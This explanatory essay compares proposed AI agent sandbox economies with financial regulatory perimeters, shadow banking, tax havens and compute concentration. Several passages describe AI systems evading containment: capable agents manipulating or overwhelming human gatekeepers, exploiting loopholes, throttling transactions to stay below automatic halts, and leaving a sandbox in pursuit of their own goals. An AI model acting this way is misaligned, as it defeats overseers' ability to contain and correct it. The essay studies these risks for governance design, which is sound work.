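# How AI agent sandboxes differ from financial regulatory perimeters, and which lessons of finance carry over

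## What are an AI agent sandbox and a financial perimeter, and why compare them?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little step-by-step supervision. It can search the web, run code, place orders and negotiate, and it may well negotiate with another agent. Some researchers expect transactions between agents to grow into a separate economic layer. They propose keeping that layer inside a bounded market, called a sandbox, and controlling its links to the human economy.

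Financial regulation also depends on boundaries. Legislators place some firms and activities under supervision and leave others outside it. Much lending and investing takes place outside, through shadow banks (firms that borrow and lend like banks but are not regulated as banks) and offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands. Business has moved around the lines legislators drew, and agents might do the same. How well the history of finance predicts this depends on how alike the two boundaries are.

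### Three meanings of "sandbox"

In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the machine or the network. A developer who does not trust a piece of code runs it there first.

Financial regulators borrowed the word "sandbox" for trial schemes. When the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, first examined the idea, its *Regulatory sandbox* described a "safe space" where businesses could test new products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. One possible user was a firm that would offer automated financial advice to a limited number of consumers. The current scheme gives firms less protection from regulation than "safe space" suggests. Under the FCA's current guidance, *Regulatory Sandbox*, firms test on real consumers, typically on a small scale and for a limited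 time, and any authorisation they receive covers only the agreed test. The FCA may waive some of its own rules for a test but cannot waive the law.

Proposals for agent markets use the word "sandbox" differently. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. This definition doesn't require isolation or a trial period, so a sandbox economy could be permanent, enormous and fully open.

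The three can be nested. The same researchers want regulators to host small pilot economies in regulatory sandboxes, such as one that manages a university campus's energy grid. In later work, they want each agent to run in its own software sandbox within the larger market.

### The sandbox economy

In one of their scenarios of what agents might trade, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, and each has an assistant. The assistants bid through a third agent. One gives way and receives compensation from the other in a virtual currency for agents, which it can then spend on a request that matters more to its user.

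The two holidaymakers are principals, meaning people or organisations that agents act for. An operator is a company that runs the models, platform or marketplace that agents use, and one company may run all three. Some agents don't need an operator's consent because their users run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and use.

Suppose the assistants settle in a stablecoin instead of a special currency. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to hold its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. Holders can transfer it on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The agent that gave way would then hold tokens it could spend far outside the market for hotel rooms. Any channel that lets value out in this way is an exit point. A common safeguard at exit points is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a financial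 firm must establish who a customer is before serving them.

Tomašev and colleagues classify sandbox economies by their origin and by the permeability of their boundary. The origin is intentional if somebody builds the economy for a purpose such as safe experimentation, and emergent if the economy arises as a by-product of many people adopting agents. Permeability is the extent to which developments inside the economy can influence the outside, and vice versa. It has no unit of measurement under this definition, so comparing the permeability of two designs requires judgement.

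A fully permeable, emergent sandbox would in practice not be a sandbox, since its agents would simply be taking part in the human economy. The researchers think we are heading roughly towards this outcome, a vast and permeable agent economy that nobody planned. They point to the spread of agents and of interoperability protocols, the shared standards that let agents from different makers find and instruct one another and use tools. Some insulation might still arise unplanned if people and agents find it awkward to transact with each other. A deliberately built sandbox is meant to provide more insulation, so that trouble inside does not spill over. The researchers cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe market collapse that many researchers attribute to automated trading, and warn that a similar crash in an unplanned, permeable agent economy could do widespread financial harm outside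 it.

Completely sealing a sandbox would defeat its purpose, because agents book rooms that people sleep in and use computing time that somebody pays for. Even a currency reserved for agents therefore has to connect with existing markets somewhere. Tomašev and colleagues call a fully impermeable sandbox "useless". They have partial insulation in mind: a separate agent currency, limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, some human oversight of those exchanges, and guardrails that operators install in advance because agents act too fast for people to supervise in real time. The larger the sandbox's share of all economic activity, the harder it becomes to shield the rest.

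For a comparison with finance, the most important part of the framework is who sets permeability. Permeability results from human choices, but Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a collective property that no single actor controls. Changing it therefore means solving a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain from restraint but each party gains more by leaving the restraint to others. For example, a marketplace that stops agents from cashing out may lose its customers to one that allows it. Yet in the same paper they call permeability "the critical and controllable design variable". Both descriptions can be true only if someone can coordinate the operators, which depends more on market structure and politics than on engineering.

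### The leakage problem

Three months later, much of the same group treated the boundary as a safety measure in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The paper considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform, will first appear as a network of more limited agents with complementary skills. It proposes keeping such a network in a market separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted gateways, and a human would verify outputs such as payments, messages and code execution before they had real-world effects.

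The researchers acknowledge that full insulation would protect best, but say it limits economic realism. They settle on a sandbox whose designers define, monitor and gate every channel in and out. This creates what they call the leakage problem. The market has economic value because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so could also let dangerous capabilities escape or form part of a chain of failures that ends in catastrophe. Human approval at the gate may not be enough, since a highly capable system could manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests. The researchers propose experimenting with several market designs, starting with narrow and controllable uses, to learn which kinds of gate work.

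Economists use "leakage" in another sense, to mean the part of a rule's intended effect that is lost when activity moves outside the rule's reach. This can happen without anything crossing a boundary, as when a firm that has never held a banking licence lends money. An agent economy could leak in both senses. An agent might send value out through a payment link that the market needs, or its principal might take the entire trade to a marketplace that doesn't control exits. Better monitoring of exit points helps with the first problem but not the second, which is the more familiar one in finance.

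### Perimeters, shadow banks and offshore centres

The regulatory perimeter is the legal line between firms or activities that fall under a set of rules and those that do not. In Britain, it defines the financial services activities for which firms need the FCA's authorisation (HM Treasury, 2025). Government and Parliament decide where it runs. The FCA's perimeter report of March 2026 lists 29 issues at or near the line. Small differences can determine which side an activity falls on. For example, a £20,000 business loan to a sole trader is inside the perimeter, but a loan of the same size to a limited company is outside. AI services can also fall on either side. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about investments is not receiving regulated advice and has no recourse to the financial ombudsman, whereas a model that a firm deploys to give financial advice probably falls within the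 FCA's remit.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments called for a review of the perimeter because they were concerned that regulation had covered too little (Zanforlin, Tower and colleagues, *The Perimeter of Financial Regulation*, 2009). The main worry was shadow banking, a term the economist Paul McCulley had coined in a 2007 speech (Kodres, *Shadow Banking*). The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gave a working definition in its own *Shadow Banking* (2011): credit intermediation, or channelling money from savers to borrowers, that involves "entities and activities outside the regular banking system".

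A money market fund, for example, takes in cash from investors who expect to withdraw it at short notice, and lends it out by buying short-term debt. To investors this feels much like a bank deposit, but it has no explicit public guarantee, so a scare can lead them all to withdraw at once. Banks are exposed too, because they invest in these funds, borrow from them and provide them with credit lines. The financial perimeter determines who must follow the rules but does little to contain losses, so in the vocabulary of sandbox economies it is extremely permeable.

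How much finance lies outside the banking perimeter depends on what one counts. Non-bank financial firms held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets, according to the FSB (2025), whose survey covers 29 jurisdictions with over 90% of global output. Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as those of banks. Bloomberg's *Shadow Banks Cross $250 Trillion Mark As Watchdog Warns on Data* (2025) calls this total "shadow banking", but it includes pension funds and insurers, most of which have their own supervisors and were never disguised banks. The FSB's narrower measure, $76.3 trillion, covers only firms whose lending may pose bank-like risks to financial stability. Even this figure does not measure how much business left banks because of regulation, since much of it would exist whatever the rules for banks. But stricter bank regulation after 2008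 did shift some lending to non-banks, as the economist Gustavo Pessoa writes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*. The economist Charles Goodhart calls this tendency the boundary problem.

Offshore finance crosses a different line, the one between jurisdictions. *Offshore Financial Centers* (2000), a staff paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines it at its simplest as the provision of financial services to non-residents. That definition would make London an offshore centre, so a later IMF definition, quoted in Global Financial Integrity's *Offshore Financial System*, adds that the services must be out of proportion to the size and financing of the domestic economy. Customers commonly choose offshore centres for lighter rules, lower taxes or secrecy. For example, an insurer might set up an offshore subsidiary and transfer some of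 its risks to it, which reduces the reserves the insurer has to hold at home.

The Cayman Islands easily pass the test of proportion. In 2000 they had 575 licensed banks for about 40,000 inhabitants. By mid-2026 they were the legal home of 31,145 investment funds, according to Cayman Finance's *Cayman fund registrations climb above 31,000 in first half of 2026* (2026). Few of the people who run this money need to live there. IMF staff noted that some very small centres may do no more than book the transaction.

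### The claimed differences

Three arguments suggest that agents should be easier to contain than money. Their force is still an open question.

One argument is that if most capable agents depend on the models and platforms of a handful of companies, a regulator has only those few firms to supervise, while a financial regulator has thousands. A related argument is that agents need hardware to run, and whoever controls that hardware could in principle switch them off. A bank supervisor has no comparable control over capital. Open-weight models are the obvious problem for both arguments.

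The remaining argument for containment is that software can record everything it does. Tomašev and colleagues want tamper-proof ledgers of all agent actions, and in their December paper they also propose tying each agent's cryptographic identity to a verified legal owner. Finance has no records this complete. The FSB still reports "severe limitations" in the data on private credit, the loans that funds and other non-banks make to companies. However, this comparison is too favorable to agents because it sets a proposed ledger against a financial system already in use.

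Tomašev and colleagues expect the most capable agents to find and exploit regulatory loopholes at a scale and speed that people cannot counter. They also expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed limit, for instance by slowing a burst of transactions so that it does not trigger an automatic halt. They base these predictions about future agents on an analogy with what people do under fixed targets.

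Another claimed difference is speed. A fund manager needs lawyers, documents and time to move offshore, while an agent might switch to another marketplace in seconds, before anyone notices. The last claim is that an agent economy has no physical border. Its parts can run in any country with a data centre, which is why the December paper calls for international agreements that leave no safe havens for misaligned agents. This looks like the weakest of the six contrasts with finance, because a transaction that exists offshore only as a booking has hardly crossed a physical border either.

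## Why does business leave a regulated sector, and would AI agents leave for the same reason?

Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that effective regulation puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves to the outsiders. A rule that placed no burden on firms would not cause this movement, but it would probably have no effect either. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a set of reform proposals from the financial crisis, gives the argument in more detail.

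### How a rule pushes business out

Suppose supervisors make banks fund more of their lending with capital, meaning money from shareholders. Capital usually costs a bank more than borrowed money, so the bank must charge borrowers more or accept a lower return. Lenders not covered by the rule can then undercut the bank. If their loans are a close enough substitute, borrowers switch to them, and investors move their money there for the higher returns.

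Banks also move business out of the regulated sector themselves. Before 2007, many set up structured investment vehicles, companies that held long-term assets funded with short-term borrowing. These vehicles were legally separate from the banks but relied on the banks' reputations.

In a crisis, creditors withdraw their money from the unprotected firms and move it to the protected banks. Those firms must then sell assets quickly, which makes the crisis worse. A boundary of this kind "almost guarantees a cycle", in which business leaves gradually during booms and returns quickly during panics.

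The same logic applies to proposals for "narrow banks", which would hold only safe assets that they could sell quickly, and would be the only banks with deposit insurance. Nineteenth-century Britain had similar institutions in the Post Office Savings Bank and the Trustee Savings Bank. But a bank that may hold only safe assets can't pay much interest or offer overdrafts, so ordinary banks outside the scheme would outgrow it and provide most of the country's credit. An agent market that allowed only harmless transactions could likewise be very safe but small, with most transactions happening outside it.

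Legislators might try to cut unregulated firms' links to the regulated sector, since these firms often depend on banks for payments and emergency credit. Banks still provide this support to non-banks they do not own, according to *Regulation and the Boundaries of the Banking Firm* (Cetorelli, 2026). But a foreign bank could provide it instead, or a group of hedge funds could set up their own institution to do so. If unregulated business stays visibly more profitable than regulated business for long enough, someone will fund it.

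Leakage does not always defeat a rule. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a large office development in London, British bank regulators were relieved that British banks would not bear the losses. They mainly wanted to keep important banks from failing, and a risky loan made elsewhere did not harm that aim. The boundary of a sandbox economy, by contrast, exists largely to protect the outside from what agents do, so an agent that leaves takes the danger to the place the designers wanted to protect. The same rate of leakage should therefore worry a sandbox designer more than it worries a bank supervisor.

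*The fundamental principles of financial regulation* offers two main ways to reduce the flow of business out of the regulated sector. Regulators can write rules that constrain firms only occasionally, ideally during booms, so that the average cost of staying inside is low. They can also draw the boundary where customers have few substitutes outside it. Exempting small firms helps them but creates a new boundary at the size limit, and firms cluster just below it.

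The first remedy suggests ranking the safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agent markets by how much reason they give users to leave. A circuit breaker, which halts trading when activity becomes abnormal, has little effect on users on an ordinary day. A small tax on every transaction between agents costs users money each time, so they always have a reason to look elsewhere.

### The border between states

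In *Border problems* (2010), Goodhart and Lastra added a second boundary, the one between states with different laws. Both boundaries matter to regulators and both are porous. In a later article, *Border Problems*, Allen and Lastra describe the second as an outgrowth of the first, since a firm that escapes the rules because it is foreign is one kind of unregulated firm. If one offshore centre tightens its rules, such a firm may move to another.

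Allen and Lastra propose a third border, between the "real world" and cyberspace. In 2017 many young companies raised money by selling digital tokens that resembled shares, and many of these sales avoided the disclosure and governance rules that normally protect investors. Cryptocurrency service providers also gathered in permissive jurisdictions and served customers elsewhere. Allen and Lastra treat this third border, too, as an aspect of the first, because online activity beyond any state's rules is unregulated activity.

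This simplification is useful for an agent economy. For a software agent that can connect to either, there may be little difference between a foreign marketplace and an unsupervised domestic one. Its principal cares whether the rules apply there and whether the service is as good.

### How much business leaves

Goodhart's argument predicts the direction of the flow but not its size, for which Britain provides a good measurement. Between 1998 and 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the predecessor of the FCA, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it supervised. The ratios ranged from 8% to 23% of risk-weighted assets and averaged 10.8%.

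Foreign banks could operate in Britain through subsidiaries or branches. Subsidiaries were separate companies and had to meet the FSA's capital requirement, while branches were part of the foreign parent and followed the rules of its home country, where the requirement was typically a flat 8%. So lenders under different rules were competing in the same market. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) compared 104 regulated banks with 173 foreign branches to see what happened when the FSA changed the requirement for some lenders and not for others.

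This comparison could mislead if supervisors raise a bank's requirement because its loans are going bad, since the bank might have cut its lending anyway. Aiyar and colleagues think this unlikely because the FSA's reviews concentrated on organisation, systems and reporting procedures. They also found that changes in a bank's bad-loan write-offs did not predict changes in its requirement. They cannot completely rule out the problem, but their estimates changed little when they controlled for past write-offs.

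When the FSA raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, growth in the bank's lending to borrowers other than households and financial firms fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. To see who filled the gap, the researchers matched each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. For each 1% that higher requirements cut from those banks' lending growth, the branch's rose by about 3%.

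This sounds as if the branches more than replaced the missing loans, but they were much smaller lenders. The average branch lent £630 million a quarter, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. Adjusting for their size and number gives the leakage:

3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

The branches undid about a third of the rule's effect on lending. The other two thirds remained, although the branches operated in the same country, lent to the same industries and faced no increase in their own requirement. Two thirds is probably an upper limit, since some borrowers may also have turned to banks abroad or to the bond market, which the study does not count. Aiyar and colleagues expect those channels to be less important than the branches. The data stop in 2007, so they cannot be used to test for the rush back in a crisis.

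Much of the lending stayed because a business loan is a custom-made contract, and the lender needs to know the borrower. A competitor with cheaper capital may not have that knowledge. In *Cross-Country Spillovers from Macroprudential Regulation*, Rubio (2017) builds a similar friction into a theoretical two-country model. Foreign lenders in the model find it harder to recover money from a borrower's house after a default, and the difficulty grows with the amount at stake. Borrowers therefore keep some of their borrowing at home even when the rules abroad are looser.

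In the long run, the share of housing collateral that borrowers pledge to domestic lenders in Rubio's model is

1 − (1 − *m*<sub>H</sub>) ÷ 2(1 − *m*<sub>F</sub>)

where *m*<sub>H</sub> and *m*<sub>F</sub> are the largest loans, as a fraction of the home's value, that domestic and foreign lenders may make. If both limits are 80%, the domestic share is 50%. If the home country alone tightens its limit to 75%, the share falls to 37.5%. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a rule can lose a substantial amount of business without losing all of it.

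American data do not show a steady move out of regulation. *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets* (Arseneau, Brang and colleagues, 2022) sorted financial institutions by whether any public agency supervised their soundness. Supervised institutions held about 65% of the assets from 1980 until the late 1990s, and their share then rose to about 75% by 2020.

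Within the supervised group, however, the share overseen by banking regulators fell, while the share overseen by securities and derivatives regulators grew. The main American tools for restraining a credit boom work through banks, and they reach only about a third of supervised assets. The timing of one important credit boom also fits Goodhart's account. Unsupervised institutions played a larger part in the expansion before the 2008 crisis, whereas supervised ones had led the expansion of the mid-1980s. Arseneau and colleagues make no claim about what caused these shifts, and their data exclude hedge funds and private equity firms, so we can't tell from the study how much lending left because of the rules. Such moves aren't always harmful, since non-bank finance can diversify funding, as CLS Blue Sky Blog notes.

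The British study is better evidence about the mechanism, and it does not support the view that boundaries are futile. But its result depends on how hard it was for borrowers to switch.

### When leaving pays

A simple calculation shows what switching costs do. Suppose the rules of a sandbox cost users 4% of the value they put through it. Trading outside costs 1%, perhaps because fraud is more common there, plus a fixed sum *F* for making the move. For a user with value *V*, leaving pays when

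0.04*V* > 0.01*V* + *F*

or, rearranged, when *V* is greater than *F* ÷ 0.03.

If *F* is $30,000, which is roughly the situation of someone who needs lawyers and a new company to move money offshore, the threshold is $1 million. If *F* is $30, the threshold falls to $1,000. A user with $5,000 would lose almost $30,000 by leaving in the first case but gain $120 in the second, even though the rule costs no more and the outside is no more attractive.

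Users may also leave because the value they trade grows. With *F* fixed at $30,000, a user who trades $400,000 has no reason to leave, but if that amount triples to $1.2 million, the user gains $6,000 by leaving. A boundary may therefore hold in the early years of an agent economy and fail later, even if nobody changes the rules or finds a new gap. The relevant value is the total a user expects to trade after moving, so someone who expects to trade $100,000 a year for 15 years is above the $1 million threshold.

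The two changes differ in which users they cause to leave. Imagine a market with ten large users, who trade $2 million each, and 990 small ones, who trade $10,000 each. When switching costs are high, only the large users gain from leaving, but they take $20 million of the market's $29.9 million. When switching costs fall, everyone gains from leaving. That moves only another $9.9 million of trading outside the regulated sector, but it raises the number of users there from 10 to 1,000.

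For tax collectors or bank supervisors, the amount of money that leaves might matter most. For the safety of an agent economy, the number of agents that leave could matter more, because a dangerous agent need not handle much money. Offshore finance would then be a poor guide to how many agents would leave through a leaky boundary, because fixed costs keep most small customers from moving offshore.

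Applying rules only occasionally is also a weaker remedy when switching is cheap. A bank is unlikely to set up a foreign affiliate to escape a requirement that applies for a few months each decade, but a user who can move for $30 might leave when such a requirement starts and return when it ends.

All these figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that users know both sets of costs and care about nothing else. The British borrowers evidently cared about something else, or faced switching costs that were not included in the listed prices.

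### Do agents fit the mechanism?

In banking, shareholders and borrowers share the cost of a capital rule. In a sandbox, the burdens would include fees, extra computing time, waits for human approval and limits on converting agent currency into ordinary money. The agent has no income of its own. Its principal pays the fees and waits, and its operator loses business if the principal finds a better offer.

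The gain from leaving goes to people and companies too. The principal gets a cheaper or faster service, and the outside operator gets a new customer. An operator inside the sandbox might open a second marketplace outside to keep the customer, much as the banks did with their investment vehicles. On this account, agents would leave because someone who stands to profit sends them.

But the principal need not consciously decide to leave. If a company tells its purchasing agent to find the lowest price and lets it choose where to buy, the agent acts on the company's incentive in every transaction. It may pick an outside marketplace because it is 3% cheaper, and the company may never learn that there was a boundary. Borrowers in Britain had to approach another bank themselves, and inertia probably helped to keep them where they were. Delegation removes some of that inertia, unless principals or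 operators restrict where their agents may trade.

An agent with aims of its own would be a different case. Goodhart's first step requires only that a rule keep someone from a "preferred, unrestricted, position", which in finance usually means lost profit. If training left an agent with a goal that the sandbox blocked, the agent would have a reason to leave that no discount could offset. The history of banking provides little evidence about that possibility, so researchers would have to study how agents behave, and the answer could differ from one model to the next.

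Business also needs a substitute outside the regulated sector before it can leave, and whether agents have one will depend on what they trade. Computing time and standard data are much the same from any seller, so a small difference in price could move a lot of trade. A long project with a trusted supplier is more like a British business loan, because the other party's knowledge of the job is valuable and hard to transfer. A marketplace with no rules is also no substitute if agents find nobody to trade with there. This protects a large sandbox against small rivals, but it would work against a sandbox that opened after most trade had settled elsewhere.

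If a permeable agent economy arises by default, as Tomašev and colleagues expect, an alternative to the sandbox will exist before the sandbox does. Designers would then have to attract business into the regulated market, whereas financial regulators mostly worry about keeping it from leaving. Large sandbox economies are still proposals, so there is no agent leakage rate to compare with the British figure of one third.

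In a crisis, depositors move their money back into banks because it is safer there. Users of AI agents would rush back to a sandbox in the same way only if it protected them too. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, an agent would have to post a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks. If an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence, the agent would forfeit the bond to an insurance pool or to the injured party. Principals might well want that protection after a wave of fraud outside the sandbox. They would then arrive together, with agents that had been trading unsupervised, when the gatekeepers had the least time to examine them.

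### Why safer agents may lose business

A costly rule can lose its effect even if no one leaves, because careful participants can lose customers to careless ones. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues warn that if rigorous safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, it will be at a disadvantage against agents without them. They call this problem adverse selection, a term economists use for markets where buyers cannot judge quality. A buyer who can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one won't pay extra for safety, so the safe one either cuts its checks or loses the sale.

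Their remedy is to certify safe agents, in the hope that certified agents can charge more. They concede that this is difficult because people can't always estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

A safety certificate will lead buyers to pay more for an agent only if they would bear the harm themselves. A company that hires an agent to handle its accounts has good reason to pay for one that won't leak them. It has much less reason to pay for one that won't contribute to a market crash, even if it could identify such an agent with certainty, because most of the damage would fall on others.

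Tomašev and colleagues propose charges for harm to third parties. In one example, an agent that adds 95% redundant data to a shared database pays a high fee, because the clutter makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone else. The fee makes sense inside the market, but it also makes staying there more expensive, especially for the agents whose behaviour the designers most want to change. Those agents would gain the most from moving to a database that charges nothing.

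The Basel I accord of 1988, which set international minimum capital requirements for banks, produced a related distortion. It sorted loans into such broad risk categories that the requirement for a good loan was higher than a bank would have chosen for itself. *The Emerging New Architecture of Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2011) describes how this gave banks a reason to sell their good loans to non-banks and keep the worse ones, which threatened to turn good banks into bad ones.

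The agent equivalent would be an inspection that costs the same for every task. Agents with harmless tasks would gain the most by avoiding it, and the sandbox would gradually fill with risky tasks. That might be tolerable, even desirable, in a market whose purpose is containment. It would be a serious problem if the sandbox depended on fees from ordinary trade, or if designers hoped to use it to learn how ordinary agents behave. Charging according to risk would reduce the distortion, but only as far as someone can measure the risk.

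### What access is worth

Although rules impose costs, banks do not usually hand back their licences, and many firms work hard to get one. Regulation can also raise profits, as *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* acknowledges. Customers may have more confidence in a regulated firm, deposit insurance lets banks raise money from the public more cheaply, and rules can keep competitors out.

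A sandbox could offer similar advantages. Its members could identify the owners of the agents they deal with, claim compensation from forfeited bonds, and build a reputation that they would lose by leaving. If these benefits are worth 2% of a user's trade in the earlier example, the gain from leaving, before the switching cost, falls from 3% to 1%. With a switching cost of $30, the user would then have to trade more than $3,000, up from $1,000, to gain by leaving. If the benefits are worth 3% or more, the user would not gain by leaving at any volume of trade.

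The results for intermediate benefits are less encouraging. Even with benefits worth 2.9%, the threshold is only $30,000. A sandbox can impose fairly burdensome rules and keep most of its small users if moving is expensive, but if moving is nearly free, membership has to be worth almost as much as the rules cost. A small increase in that cost could then make many users leave at once. The value of access therefore matters more for agents than for banks, because buildings, staff and long-standing customers also keep banks in place.

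Part of a banking licence's value comes from the law. Allen and Lastra explain that a licence permits a firm to do something the law otherwise forbids. If anyone could take deposits, permission to do so would be worth much less. If a sandbox's members could do nothing that outsiders can't, it would have to rely on the quality of its services. Tomašev and colleagues suggest reserving actions in high-stakes domains for certified agents with sufficient security. This rule would resemble a licence if it also bound outsiders, but a marketplace can enforce it only among its own members. Applying it to outsiders takes legislation, or the cooperation of the banks and other companies that agents need to deal with.

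Members may also press for weaker rules. Those who value their access but dislike the requirements attached to it can campaign to lighten them, citing competitors outside. According to *Financial Regulation* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2026), bank competitiveness and the American movement against regulation both feature in the recent debate. A sandbox that loosened its rules under such pressure could keep all its members and still lose much of its protective effect.

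Even a firm that values its licence may move some of its business outside the regulated sector. The banks that sponsored investment vehicles before 2007 intended to keep their own licences. Some foreign banking groups in Britain owned both a regulated subsidiary and an unregulated branch, and preliminary work by Aiyar and colleagues suggests that these groups moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch when the subsidiary's requirement rose. The shift was larger than between unrelated lenders, presumably because the group already knew the borrower and could keep the profit. A principal could likewise keep a certified agent inside the sandbox for work that needs a certificate, and run a second agent outside for everything else.

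## Does having a few large operators make agents easier to contain than capital?

Offshore finance is hard to shut down because sovereign states compete to host it and none can order another to stop. A small state that offers lighter rules collects fees and creates work for local lawyers and bankers, while other countries bear most of the losses from unpaid tax and failed banks. AI agents depend on hardware and models from a much smaller group of suppliers. If one or two governments can regulate those suppliers, containing agents might not require a hundred governments to agree.

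### Why closing some havens helps the others

Suppose ten tax havens equally share $1 billion a year in fees from foreigners who want secrecy. Eight of them agree to stop, and their customers move to the other two instead of going home. Each remaining haven now earns $500 million instead of $100 million, so it has five times as much to lose by joining the agreement. Elsayyad and Konrad (2012) reach the same result in a formal model in *Fighting multiple tax havens*. They conclude that dealing with havens one after another costs more than a single "big bang" agreement and may never finish.

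The G20 governments took the gradual approach in April 2009. They threatened to sanction any haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties for exchanging bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, but a full network between 52 havens and the rest of the world would have needed about 11,000. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed that year were with other havens, so those treaties did not help the countries losing tax revenue.

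In *The End of Bank Secrecy* (2014), Johannesen and Zucman tracked the money using confidential quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements. The data covered deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011, broken down by the depositor's country. They could follow French deposits in Switzerland, for example, before and after the two countries agreed to exchange information, and compare them with deposits that no treaty covered.

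A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11% compared with deposits that no treaty covered. Some of the covered deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half of the covered deposits, as the researchers think likely, the evaders cut their own deposits by roughly 22%.

Little of the money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in the havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion between 2007 and 2011. Each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

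These differences probably reflect the treaties rather than a wider decline in the more cooperative havens. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties.

The treaties were also weak, because a tax authority had to ask about a specific person and give good grounds for suspicion. The United States made only 894 requests in five years under more than 80 treaties, even though a single Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Some depositors moved their money anyway, which suggests that moving it was easy.

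### What wider coverage achieved

In 2014, governments agreed on the Common Reporting Standard. Under it, banks report foreign customers' balances and investment income every year, and tax authorities send the information to each customer's home country without waiting for a request. The standard had 125 participating tax administrations by 2025, including those of the main offshore centres. The United States has not joined and runs a separate system.

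*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) compared foreign deposits in tax havens with those elsewhere between late 2014 and 2017. After a haven passed the law needed to apply the standard, deposits there fell by 11.9%. Once the standard took effect, deposits in the United States were 10.9% higher than in other countries that were not havens. Deposits fell by $46 billion in the havens and rose by $60 billion in the United States, but data on total deposits cannot show whether the same money moved from one to the other. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019), an IMF study of a longer period, put the average fall in offshore deposits at 25%.

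The 11.9% drop is only slightly larger than the 11% from the earlier treaties, but under automatic reporting a deposit can become visible without moving. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, a review for the EU Tax Observatory, notes that total offshore wealth has not fallen. But in Denmark, the standard closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap. Johannesen and Zucman, by contrast, found no sign that the earlier treaties made European owners of Swiss accounts declare more of their interest.

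Other countries may do less well than Denmark. Havens report about 40% less wealth than researchers estimate they hold, and some money has moved into assets the standard does not yet cover, such as property in Britain. The money returning home rose by up to 73% where havens enforced the standard strictly, but researchers found no response where enforcement was weak.

The number of agents that leave a marketplace is therefore a poor measure of a rule's success. If the same duties apply at the next marketplace, moving there does little harm. It is harder to get the last large holdout to join, and in finance nobody could compel the world's biggest centre to do it.

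### How concentrated the supply of AI is

The United States is even more dominant in AI than in finance. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers five of the top developers of frontier models (the most capable available): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. All five are American companies or belong to one. Epoch AI measures their computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 range from 615,000 for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI, and total about 6.1 million for the five.

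A few companies also own most of the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022. Three quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute*. Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue.

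The wider cloud market, where companies rent computing power of all kinds, is somewhat less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, as Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had 4%.

Companies that develop AI models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A regulator could therefore act through the company that offers the model or the one that supplies its computing power.

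Controlling the leading developers would not bring all the hardware under control, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI compute is still used for other things, although the top developers' share is growing. The ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips. Some users also run open-weight models, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts about four months behind the best closed ones.

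### Compute as a control point

An agent can act only while a chip somewhere is running its model. Egan and Heim (2023) based a regulatory proposal on AI's dependence on hardware in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Once a company has exported a chip, nobody can call it back or control its use. A cloud provider, by contrast, can stop supplying computing power at any time. Providers already record how many hours each customer uses a chip so they can bill for them, and a government could use the same records to impose a cap or a surcharge.

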